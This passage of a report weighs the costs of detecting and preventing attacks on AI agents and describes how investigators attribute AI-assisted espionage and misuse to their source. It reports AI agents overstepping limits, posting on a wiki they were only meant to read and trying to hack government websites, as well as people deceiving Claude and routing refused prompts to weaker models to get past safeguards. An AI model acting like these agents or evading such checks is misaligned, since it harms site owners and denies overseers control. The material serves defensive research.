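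Agents that operate a computer screen are harder to restrict, because the planning model has to prepare for pop-ups and buttons it cannot see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for such agents by having it write long plans with many fallback steps, which used 1.88 times as many tokens. With strong models the agent kept up to 57% of its normal performance, but that figure counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. Attackers could still mislead the agent with a fake cookie notice, because clicking on cookie notices was already part of the plan.

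A restriction can even make agents much less useful without protecting them. *INFUSE* (2026) tested Progent, which limits the tool calls an agent may make, on agents that run commands on a computer. On three of the four models with usable measurements, the agents' usefulness fell by 64% to 75%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, successful attacks rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. These results apply to the researchers' own adaptation of Progent, and Progent may work better elsewhere.

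### Tests of both approaches side by side

No published study appears to compare detection and prevention for the same service by counting compute, staff, lost work and the harm done before an attack is discovered. The closest are tests that run both kinds of defence on the same tasks and attacks.

The most useful comes from Amazon. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built 90 cases in which an attacker tries to corrupt the task an agent is already doing. In one, a buyer claims that the shop's policy allows a refund of $1,074.99, although the order record allows only $899.99. The researchers tested each defence with five models:

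| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Detecting and removing suspicious text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Limiting tool calls (Progent) | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| Separating instructions from data (CaMeL) | 1.3% | 13.3% |

If one task in 100 contained an attack, a company that chose CaMeL over the text remover would prevent about 53 more successful attacks per 100,000 tasks but complete about 84,000 fewer of those tasks. Few companies would accept that trade unless a single successful attack could ruin them.

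*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar pattern. With PromptArmor, which has a language model remove suspicious text, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. With CaMeL, 2.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 27.5% of its tasks. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so there may have been only three successful attacks with PromptArmor and one with CaMeL.

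These comparisons probably make detection look better than it is. A filter's result holds only for attacks like those in the test, and Nasr and colleagues got past most of the detectors they studied once they adapted their attacks. CaMeL's protection against added steps doesn't depend on how an attack is worded. CaMeL's results vary so much between tests that a company should measure how many fewer of its own tasks are completed with CaMeL before rejecting it.

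### A simple model of yearly cost

A company can put both options into the same formula:

yearly cost = K + cN + hF + A × L(t)

- K is the fixed cost, such as staff and development.
- N is the number of tasks a year, and c is the extra compute cost per task.
- F is the number of harmless tasks that the defence interrupts or prevents, and h is the cost of each.
- A is the number of attempted attacks a year.
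- L(t) is the average loss per attempt if it takes t hours to detect an attack.

This example is invented, although its 13% loss of tasks and tripled compute are close to the measurements above. A company runs an office assistant that handles 10 million tasks a year. Attackers try to hijack it 2,000 times, and every attempt would succeed without a defence. A hijacked assistant leaks documents, which costs the company $100 immediately and $50 for each hour the leak continues, up to 24 hours. An attack that nobody stops therefore costs $1,300.

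For detection, the assumptions are:

- Staff and storage cost $1 million a year, and compute costs $0.001 per task.
- The detector flags 0.1% of harmless tasks, and each false alarm costs $5 to handle.
- It catches 90% of attacks, and staff stop each of those after one hour.

For prevention, they are:

- Building and maintaining a restricted agent costs $500,000 a year, and the extra compute costs $0.04 per task.
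- The agent completes 13% fewer tasks, each worth $2.
- The design stops 99% of attacks.

| Yearly cost | No defence | Detection | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $0 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Extra compute | $0 | $10,000 | $400,000 |
| False alarms or lost tasks | $0 | $50,000 | $2,600,000 |
| Losses from attacks | $2,600,000 | $530,000 | $26,000 |
| Total | $2,600,000 | $1,590,000 | $3,526,000 |

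Detection wins easily here. Prevention is even worse than having no defence, because the lost tasks alone cost as much as all the attacks.

Now suppose the company lets the assistant pay invoices. A successful attack immediately sends $5,000 to a criminal and does no further harm. All the other assumptions stay the same. Having no defence costs $10 million a year, and prevention costs $3.6 million. Detection costs $11.06 million, because the money has gone by the time anyone reads the alarm.

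A detector could do better in the second example if it held suspicious payments until someone had checked them, which would make it a preventive measure too. If it caught 90% of the attacks in time, the total cost would fall to about $2.1 million, less than the cost of the restricted design. The restricted design would be cheaper if attackers learned to get more than about a quarter of their attempts past the detector.

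The company could instead restrict only the tasks that involve payments and remove the payment tool from all the others. If 1% of tasks involve payments, extra compute and lost tasks would cost about $30,000 instead of $3 million, bringing the total to about $630,000, the lowest of all the options. Prevention is much cheaper when a company can confine it to the few actions that do immediate harm.

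The next table returns to the first example and changes one input at a time. It gives the point at which prevention becomes cheaper than detection:

| Input | Value in the example | Prevention becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect an attack | 1 hour | above about 22.5 hours |
| Harmless tasks flagged | 0.1% | above about 4% |
| Attempted attacks a year | 2,000 | above about 9,700 |
| Immediate loss per attack | $100 | above about $1,080 |
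| Tasks lost to the restricted design | 13% | below about 3.3% |
| Value of a completed task | $2 | below about $0.51 |

Some real measurements are close to these limits. The monitor AlignmentCheck flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions, even with a strong underlying model. At that rate, false alarms would cost $1.9 million and remove nearly all of detection's advantage. The company would do better with no defence if it took more than about 12 hours to detect an attack.

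The number of attacks is the hardest input to estimate. Raff and colleagues recommend random checks of ordinary traffic, which can at least put an upper limit on that number.

### When attackers automate their side

In the model, the number of attacks and the detector's catch rate are fixed, but attackers respond to detection. In the past, a spy agency would develop its own malware and use it until security companies learned to recognise it. The agency then had to spend time and money building something new.

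In the espionage operation against Ukrainian and other European bodies that Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006, AI agents rebuilt the malware whenever a security product recognised it, then placed the new version on disposable servers, ready for use. People stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions. A security analyst might spend hours describing a new malicious file, and the attacker could then make that description useless with only some computing time.

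Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", though it says that attackers can "at least in theory" get past traditional detection faster than defenders can update it, and describes the threat as one to "static detections alone". Static detections recognise a file by its contents, such as a particular sequence of bytes.

An attacker who rebuilds a malware file still has to do the same things with it. GTG-20006 misused the normal sign-in process of cloud email services, registered its own devices in victims' organisations and exported whole mailboxes. It also linked its own browsers to victims' WhatsApp accounts and copied their conversations. A defender can look for a newly registered device that soon downloads years of email, whatever malware the attacker used earlier. The attacker could copy the mailbox more slowly or take only part of it, but would then give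 the defender more time or get less information.

However, behaviour is a less precise clue than a file. Employees also register new phones and move their old email to them, so a rule that catches the spy will sometimes flag a legitimate employee. Looking for behaviour instead of files makes detection harder to evade, but it may also raise the cost of false alarms.

Defenders also automate some of their work. At Cisco, a language model drafts the first report on each new attack technique, and other software turns the technique into training examples before many real attacks have arrived. Analysts correct the reports and write the text-matching rules. At Hugging Face, agents took hours to do investigative work that would otherwise have taken days.

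Mistakes still do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker's agent can try a hundred versions of a file, needs only one to work, and loses almost nothing when the others fail. A defender who releases a bad update may block thousands of customers, which is why Cisco takes days or weeks to replace a detection model even though software does much of the work. Automation lowers the defender's labour costs, but the defender still has to test for false alarms.

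Automating with Claude also exposed GTG-20006 to a new risk. Its agents had to send their work through the model provider, Anthropic, which noticed and stopped them. Security products on the victims' computers could not recognise the rebuilt malware, but the requests to rebuild it were evidence of the attack.

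## How do defenders work out who is behind an attack?

The requests that exposed GTG-20006 also helped Anthropic work out who had sent them. Attribution means establishing which account, person, organisation or state is responsible for an attack. If an AI agent carried out the attack, investigators also want to know which model it used and who was running it.

### From an account to a state

Investigators can often identify who ran an operation but not who paid for it. For example, Anthropic removed an account that had rewritten news stories for about 70 fake local news sites. The sites looked independent, but shared servers linked them to a single operator. Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that supported whichever political side was paying. Some of the articles seemed to serve customers with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic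 Republic of Congo. Anthropic could not confirm who those customers were, and it found no evidence that a government had directed the work.

In another case, Anthropic concluded that the Russian state had directed an operation in which a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a local radio station. Anthropic connected this person to Politology, an organisation that it believes Russia's foreign intelligence service took over in late 2023. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence, supplied the first tip and independently confirmed who was involved.

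Each step in tracing an attack to its source adds uncertainty. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure which person used an account, 90% sure which organisation that person works for, and 80% sure which state controls that organisation. If identifying the state depends on all three links, the investigator should be only about 68% sure of it (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8).

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), by Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, is the best-known account of how investigators work out who is behind an attack. It describes attribution as a judgement that can be more or less certain, rather than a technical problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. In Rid and Buchanan's view, the quality of that judgement depends on the investigators' skill, the time they have and the mistakes the attacker makes. They separate three questions: how the attack worked, what kind of operation it belonged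 to, and who ordered it and why. Computer records are most useful for the first question, while the last also requires knowledge of politics.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Servers, web domains and network addresses can connect one attack to another, but they identify an organisation only if a record such as a registration or bill ties it to them. Payment and login records can help an investigator identify a person, though a card may be stolen and several people may share an account. Infrastructure from the same supplier can also appear to belong to the same owner, as in the distillation campaigns.

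An attacker's language and working hours suggest where they live, but each can fit several countries. A French speaker could live in France, Belgium or Senegal. Working hours point to a time zone, and Beijing shares its time zone with Singapore, Manila and Perth.

An attacker's choice of target can reveal a motive. Few criminals would spend several days reverse-engineering a drone's vision system, as GTG-20006 did, unless they had a buyer. But several governments may want the same secrets, so the target alone may not identify which one is behind an attack.

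Attackers also make mistakes. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, who used the name "frkoo", exposed the address of a server used to prepare attacks, along with several access tokens for Telegram bots. Such mistakes can be very informative, because attackers have little reason to make them on purpose unless they want to mislead.

AI providers can also use what users tell the model. The operator in Bangui had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The contracts revealed much more about the operation's purpose than a network address could.

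Users also lie to the model. In an espionage operation Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. A claim a user makes to get past a refusal is therefore weak evidence of who they are. A detail the user mentions only because a task requires it, such as the employer's name on a contract, is usually more reliable.

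### How clues combine

Bayes' rule shows how much a clue should change an investigator's mind. It is easiest to use with odds, which divide the probability that a suspect is responsible by the probability that it is not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the clue is if the suspect is responsible as it is if someone else is.

Suppose that an investigator starts with a 20% probability that a certain group carried out an attack. The odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Two clues then come in:

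- The attacker used a server from one of the group's earlier attacks. This is 10 times as likely if the group is responsible, so the odds rise to 2.5, a probability of about 71%.
- The targets match the group's usual interests, which is five times as likely if the group is responsible. The odds rise to 12.5, a probability of about 93%.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent. Suppose the second clue is a report from another security company that also names the group. If that company based its conclusion on the same server, its report adds no new evidence, and the probability should stay at 71%.

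In a false flag operation, an attacker plants clues that point to someone else. Suppose a group leaves a certain trace in 50% of its attacks and other attackers leave it in 5% of theirs, so the trace is 10 times as common in the group's attacks. If others copy the trace until it appears in 25% of their attacks, it is only twice as common in the group's. The attacker does not have to fool the investigator completely, because a clue loses much of its value once people know it is easy to fake.

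| Assumption | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent clues | 12.5 | 93% |
| The second clue repeats the first | 2.5 | 71% |
| Others often plant the first clue | 2.5 | 71% |
| Two independent clues, but a starting probability of 2% | 1.02 | 51% |

Investigators rarely publish such numbers. Instead, they report high or moderate confidence, which should reflect how many independent clues they have and how well they have excluded other suspects. "Consistent with" is a weaker phrase, and Anthropic uses it when it links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, a group that others associate with Russian intelligence. A clue that is consistent with one suspect can fit ten others equally well, in which case its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Readers therefore need to know the clues as well as the conclusion.

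### The dispute over GTG-1002

The 2025 espionage case caused a public argument about how much evidence a company should give. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, GTG-1002, that used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, the company said it had "high confidence" in this but did not explain why in its 13-page report. The report also left out indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as addresses or files, that others can use to recognise the same attacker.

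Some researchers called the report "made up" or said Anthropic had overstated the incident, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish indicators so that other defenders can check for signs of the same attack.

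Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the company had given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had agreements, but did not want to share them with the general public. He also described some of the evidence for a link to China:

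- The attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups.
- The targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would probably have wanted.
- The group mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., took weekends off and appeared to do nothing on a Chinese holiday.

Klein added that he could not disclose everything. The working hours and the holiday are largely one clue, since both suggest a team that follows a Chinese calendar. A private contractor or a criminal gang with an office might follow the same calendar. Automation also makes the timing of activity harder to interpret. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and in one typical sequence it worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The times of those reviews would be better evidence of where people live than the times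 of all requests.

The overlap with earlier groups could be much stronger evidence that a state was involved, but outsiders cannot examine it. Other companies could have compared a published server address with their own records of Chinese operations. The evidence Klein made public supports a link to China better than a link to its government.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a different doubt in the same article. She found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose provider was likely to notice them when they could have used a private one. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, perhaps to send Washington a message. Later cases make this explanation less necessary, because many people evidently consider Claude worth the risk of discovery. GTG-20006 also used it for espionage, and Chinese AI companies went to great lengths to get access to it.

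### The operators in Changsha

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a group of Chinese speakers that it tracks as GTG-10007. It believes they probably live in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. Two were undergraduates in the School of Computer and Communication Engineering at a university in Hunan. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

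The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Its agents also searched for unknown flaws in security products, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Thirteen other agents ran on a schedule to collect public documents, including material on the US military.

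Anthropic calls this espionage and says that the collected material matched state intelligence priorities, but it does not say that a state directed the group. Students might have worked for a government, for a contractor that hoped to sell to one, or on their own to build a portfolio of attacks. The group's choice of victims does not show which. Its automated searches covered many countries, but according to Anthropic its members did hands-on work only against victims in China, which would be unusual for a foreign intelligence operation.

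Anthropic also does not explain how it learned about the internship and the interviews. A user may have asked Claude for help with a job application, but that is a guess.

Outsiders can confirm that the two security companies exist and hire people with such skills, but not who used the accounts, what the prompts contained or which organisations lost data. Anthropic published indicators for several other groups in the same report but none for GTG-10007, so a company that suspects it was a victim has no server address or file to look for in its records. The risk that a mistake could ruin an innocent person's career is a good reason not to name two students publicly, but a weaker reason to withhold server addresses.

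Details also change as others repeat them. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* at one point describes the operation as the work of two Chinese undergraduates. Anthropic claims that two of the operators were undergraduates, which doesn't rule out older colleagues or an employer.

### Why skill has become a weaker clue

Anthropic now argues that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". CyberScoop notes that investigators have for decades treated a sophisticated operation as a sign of a state and a crude one as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals. It would once have seemed unlikely for students to know of more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities.

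One of its examples is a French-speaking activist who attacked political parties, media and think tanks in Europe. Working alone with Claude and stolen API keys, the activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, partly through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular system for running websites. The activist also built a search engine for looking up supporters of a political movement by name. A victim who saw only the results might have suspected a well-funded team.

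AI has made an attack's apparent skill weaker evidence that a state is behind it. Suppose that 80% of state attacks and 10% of other attacks used to look highly skilled. By Bayes' rule, seeing high skill then multiplied the odds of a state attacker by eight. If AI raises the share of other attacks that look highly skilled to 60%, this likelihood ratio falls to about 1.3, which makes skill almost useless as a clue.

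In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched the users' activity to MITRE's standard list of attack techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible harm.

Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the other parts of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in them. The number of techniques was a similarly poor guide, with a correlation of 0.27. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users. It stood out because it had built a system in which Claude carried out successive stages of an attack with little help.

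These figures describe how dangerous a user is, not who the user is. The study did not compare state hackers with criminals, so the argument that skill no longer separates them rests on Anthropic's selected case studies. The study also includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. More careful attackers may be missing, and they may still be the ones with government backing.

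The skill shown in an attack is a clue to who is behind it, but that clue has probably weakened more for victims than for providers. A victim who sees a well-made attack cannot tell how much of it the attacker understood. The provider can read the attacker's instructions to the model and see whether they come from an expert who corrects its mistakes or from someone who tells it to find valuable data and leaves the work to it. Both can still look at what the attacker does with the stolen material. For example, the activist exposed political opponents, the ShinyHunters affiliates demanded money and GTG-20006 collected military technology.

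### When the suspect is an AI agent

If an AI agent attacks a website, knowing which model it used does not reveal who was running the agent. A developer may be testing its own model, or a customer may have rented it. If the model is open-weight, anyone with enough computing power could be responsible.

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on the site collusion.wiki, describes a case in which researchers tried to answer both questions from public traces. AI agents left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German-language wiki in May and June 2026. The agents were supposed to look up information on the web without writing anything there, but they used the wiki to share answers.

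The evidence that the agents used OpenAI's models was fairly direct. Many gave themselves names such as "OpenAIResearcher". About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses at Microsoft Azure, a cloud service on which OpenAI relies heavily. The tool that OpenAI's models use to fetch web pages also usually visited the same page within minutes of an edit. These visits are much stronger evidence than the names or addresses, since an agent can give itself any name and Azure has many customers.

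None of this ruled out an outside customer running OpenAI's models on Azure, but the researchers gave several reasons to doubt that explanation. The agents used more than 3,700 different names over six weeks, which would have been expensive for an outsider. They also tried hacking methods that OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked. On 21 June, people using addresses registered to OpenAI began reading the pages, and the agents almost entirely stopped posting the next day. The timing suggests that those readers could stop the agents.

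OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. Investigators of human spies seldom get such a clear answer. The confirmation shows that outsiders can sometimes identify an agent's operator without access to private records. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's own records settled the question.

Researchers at Transluce, a US non-profit that studies AI behaviour, and other organisations then used the wiki case to judge whether the same agents were behind other incidents. For *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security threats. They found that agents had tried to hack three providers of public data while doing ordinary research tasks. They linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare to the wiki agents because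 the targets, tactics and timing matched, but did not link the attempt on the University of New Mexico's digital library. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

A week later, on 30 September, the researchers reported attempts on US and Canadian government websites in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). They found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, mostly in search of divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests carried attack code, and the attacks apparently failed. They wrote, "We do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", and added only that the tactics were consistent with earlier activity they had attributed to the company.

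The caution was justified because the agents could have behaved alike without having the same owner. They had sent their requests through the same Portuguese web archive, looked for similarly obscure data and probed for weaknesses at about the same time, but any agent that cannot reach a page directly may discover that it can go through the archive instead. The number of possible suspects had also grown. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures between July and September by Anthropic, Meta and Google that their models, too, had hacked outside organisations.

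The evidence was better for an attempted attack on the US Department of Education in June. Agents sent over 200,000 requests to one of its websites, and more than 10,000 of these contained a tag beginning with "oai". Nearly all the tagged requests matched one question about school counsellors from a public test called DeepSearchQA. Anyone can download the test questions, so the fact that Google created them does not make it a suspect.

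Canada said there was no sign that anyone had compromised its systems, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026). OpenAI said it was investigating, according to Deutschlandfunk's *OpenAI im Verdacht* (2026). The German headline ("OpenAI under suspicion") is stronger than the researchers' wording, although the article includes their caveat.

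Sometimes both the model and its operator are unknown, as in two cases from October 2026 listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*. In one, an agent had spread its code over 42 web addresses to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. In a third case, the investigators identified models from MiniMax, Z.ai and xAI that had tried to get past website restrictions during public tests, but the model names alone do not show who ran those tests.

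### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

One reason to attribute attacks is to deter future ones. Attackers may hold back if they expect punishment, but a defender who is unsure who was responsible may punish nobody or the wrong party.

Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky analysed this problem mathematically in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020). In their model, several possible attackers each decide whether to attack. The defender receives an unreliable signal about who attacked and wants to retaliate only against whoever was responsible.

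They found that when one state attacks more often, others are encouraged to attack too, because suspicion falls first on the more active state. In the earlier example, a suspect with a starting probability of 20% reached 93% after two clues. If a more active rival reduces the starting probability to 10%, the same clues raise it only to about 85%. A defender who retaliates only when at least 90% sure would no longer act against this suspect, so attacking becomes safer for it.

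Better attribution usually strengthens deterrence, but Baliga and colleagues also proved that some improvements can weaken it. Insisting on too much certainty is one example. Suppose that a defender retaliates when it is at least 75% sure, and that 100 attacks each leave evidence that makes it 80% sure of a suspect. It retaliates every time and is right in 80 cases. A more thorough investigation then makes it completely sure in 50 cases but only 60% sure in the other 50. The defender now retaliates 50 times and never punishes an innocent party. However, 30 guilty attackers it would previously have punished escape, and future attackers can take that into account.

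## How do anonymised and borrowed tools affect detection and attribution?

Some attackers deliberately hide who they are by sending requests through other people's internet connections, buying access from an intermediary or using a stolen key, so the records a provider checks first point to somebody else. Others use services that keep few records, or run a model on their own machines. All of these methods except stolen keys have many honest users, so using one of them is weak evidence of an attack.

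### Residential proxies and throwaway accounts

A provider normally sees the network address a request comes from, which gives a rough location. A residential proxy replaces that address with an ordinary household's. A throwaway account hides the person's name behind a new email address and an invented identity. It also lets the attacker escape any detector that tracks accounts over time, because the detector has to start again with each new account.

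Anonymised and borrowed tools do not change what the attacker asks for. Anthropic describes a person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce invented news supporting the Awami League party. A custom program wrote the requests, and every batch was for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 picture descriptions. A new email address does not hide such a pattern, and Anthropic has since built detectors for it.

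Content checks also work without knowing who the user is. A bird flu researcher used a rented US server and an anonymous email account to hide who they were. Anthropic's classifiers still blocked the work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic estimated gave only limited help.

Users who hide their location sometimes identify themselves in their messages to the model. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the people behind three Iranian propaganda operations used foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through a server elsewhere. But they repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. Anthropic checked these statements against public sources and linked each operation to a state-aligned propaganda body.

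The tools can also help investigators link accounts. In two of three connected Chinese surveillance cases, Anthropic found traffic leaving the same commercial VPN server. The shared server is useful but not strong evidence of a link, because it may have thousands of unrelated customers. Blocking its address would affect them too. Blocking a residential proxy's address could cut off a family that doesn't know a stranger is using its connection.

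### Resellers that mix many customers

A reseller opens accounts with a model provider and sells access to them. Its customers never deal with the provider, so the account record describes the reseller at best. Anthropic found that a customer of one such reseller had used Claude to write a whole grant application in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

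A detector that adds up evidence by account can miss an attacker when several customers share the account. The cumulative-sum monitor in the earlier example had a threshold of 3. Suppose one person sends five requests in a row, each twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. Each adds 0.69, so the total passes 3 at the fifth request. If two harmless requests from other customers follow each suspicious one, and each harmless request subtracts 0.69, the total returns to zero every time and never exceeds 0.69. Keeping a separate total for each conversation prevents this dilution, unless the attacker divides the work among several conversations.

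Relays leave patterns of their own, though, such as one account handling a dozen unrelated subjects at a volume no individual could produce. The operator of the orthopoxvirus relay also logged in through proxies that a previously banned group of accounts had used. Anthropic says it often removes reseller accounts like those behind the fake dating apps through general checks for account abuse, which don't depend on recognising the fraud. But many legitimate software companies also send their customers' requests through one account, so mixed traffic alone doesn't prove that a reseller is unauthorised.

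A relay can also lead investigators to blame the wrong party. DeepSeek secretly forwarded requests to Claude to collect training data. Some came from an IT operator working with data from a Russian defence agency, and others came from engineers who were building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau and believed they were using DeepSeek's model. An investigator who looked only at the prompts might have concluded that both organisations had obtained Claude accounts, while one who looked only at the accounts might have blamed DeepSeek for police surveillance. Investigators therefore have to establish separately who ran the relay and who wrote each request.

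Some resellers steal from their customers. A group that speaks Russian and Ukrainian, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent the requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. A customer who only wanted a discount could then appear in Anthropic's records as the source of someone else's attack.

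### Stolen keys as cover

A stolen key hides the attacker and can lead the provider to suspect the key's owner instead. Anthropic explains that a thief can sell the key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and that the activity is attributed to the owner.

Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys during several break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity service and continued to attack a non-profit they had already breached. The affiliate known as frkoo also worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

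GTG-50029, Anthropic's name for the French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, ran a month-long campaign in spring 2026 entirely on stolen keys. The activist's software rotated among the keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' traffic. Anthropic does not say when it first noticed the campaign, so detection did not necessarily take a month.

Rotating requests among stolen keys makes a change in volume much harder to notice. Suppose 30 stolen keys normally carry 1,000 requests a day each, and the attacker needs to send 3,000 more. Sending them all through one key would quadruple its traffic, but spreading them over all 30 would add only 10% to each, which could be an ordinary day's variation. The subject of the requests might still give the attacker away. If a furniture shop's key starts carrying requests about breaking into websites, the provider has a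 reason to ask the owner about them.

An innocent owner usually wants to help, which gives investigators evidence they don't get from a dishonest reseller. The owner can identify which requests came from someone else and look for where the key leaked. Anthropic evidently connected requests made under different customers' names, because it concluded that GTG-50029 was one person. It published network addresses and domains that the activist had used, but no name.

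Cancelling a stolen key may interrupt the owner's business, while an attacker who has 29 other keys loses little. Banning the owner's account would punish the victim.

### What zero data retention removes

Proxies, resellers and stolen keys hide who sent a request, but the provider still has its text. Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep the text after the model answers.

By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. These logs may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. OpenAI leaves prompts and answers out of the logs for businesses it has approved for zero data retention. One exception is images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review.

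Classifiers can still check a request while the model is answering. However, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its existing checks for zero-retention customers judge each interaction alone. The provider therefore can't recognise a plan from requests that look harmless separately. Without stored records, it also can't search old traffic when it learns of a new kind of attack. OpenAI could search its old model runs after the break-in at Hugging Face only because it had kept the records.

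Account and payment records remain, but if the customer is an intermediary, those records identify only the intermediary. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models if it needs to investigate a severe risk. It can then keep requests that its classifiers flag and have staff read them. But it must notify the customer in writing beforehand, which would warn a dishonest customer.

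### A research platform that came back within days

One operation combined relays, resellers, false accounts and zero data retention. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier for biological dangers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to study how it could spread more easily and better evade immunity. Such work can help develop vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to work at a military research institute. The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic was still worried enough to investigate.

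It found that the request would normally have gone through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to language models. Many were virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, and some had links to military institutions. The platform sent their requests through US servers to hide their location and used a service with zero data retention to hide the content. Its developers also used Claude outside that service, through resellers and false accounts. In those conversations, they described the researchers as customers who were sensitive to blocked requests.

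Anthropic's wording suggests that the blocked grant request arrived by a different route from usual. If so, the discovery depended partly on luck. On the usual route, a classifier might still have blocked the request, but investigators would probably have had no stored text to read afterwards.

Anthropic banned all the associated accounts in May, worked with partners to take down the relays, and told governments and the other affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks the developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, while researchers still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention.

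The developers also changed the platform so that it sent biology prompts to models with weaker safeguards. They tested the change with prompts that Claude would normally refuse, and the test failed if any reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers described it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The change kept dangerous requests away from Claude, but it also denied Anthropic the kind of evidence that had exposed the platform. Strict safeguards can push a user towards another provider that may detect less.

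Only Anthropic has described this case, and it has argued publicly that providers need to keep data to detect such activity. It withholds the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check the military connection. It doesn't accuse the scientists of intending harm. It searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

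### Open-weight models run privately

When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machines, its developer receives no prompts, account details or payments. A probe on the developer's servers has no activations to read. The developer can't ban the user or take back the model.

A consultant used Claude to build Lakana 360, a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The finished version runs on the service's own premises and uses local language models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended the use of Claude in the engineering work, but says the ban did not affect the system already in use.

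The consultant had planned for local models but still used Claude to write the software. A defence researcher in China, who built software for choosing air-defence targets, also ran a private model alongside Claude. This suggests that hosted models still offered these users something extra. As long as they do, providers will see some evidence of the work, even if they cannot see the finished product in use. They will probably see less as open-weight models improve.

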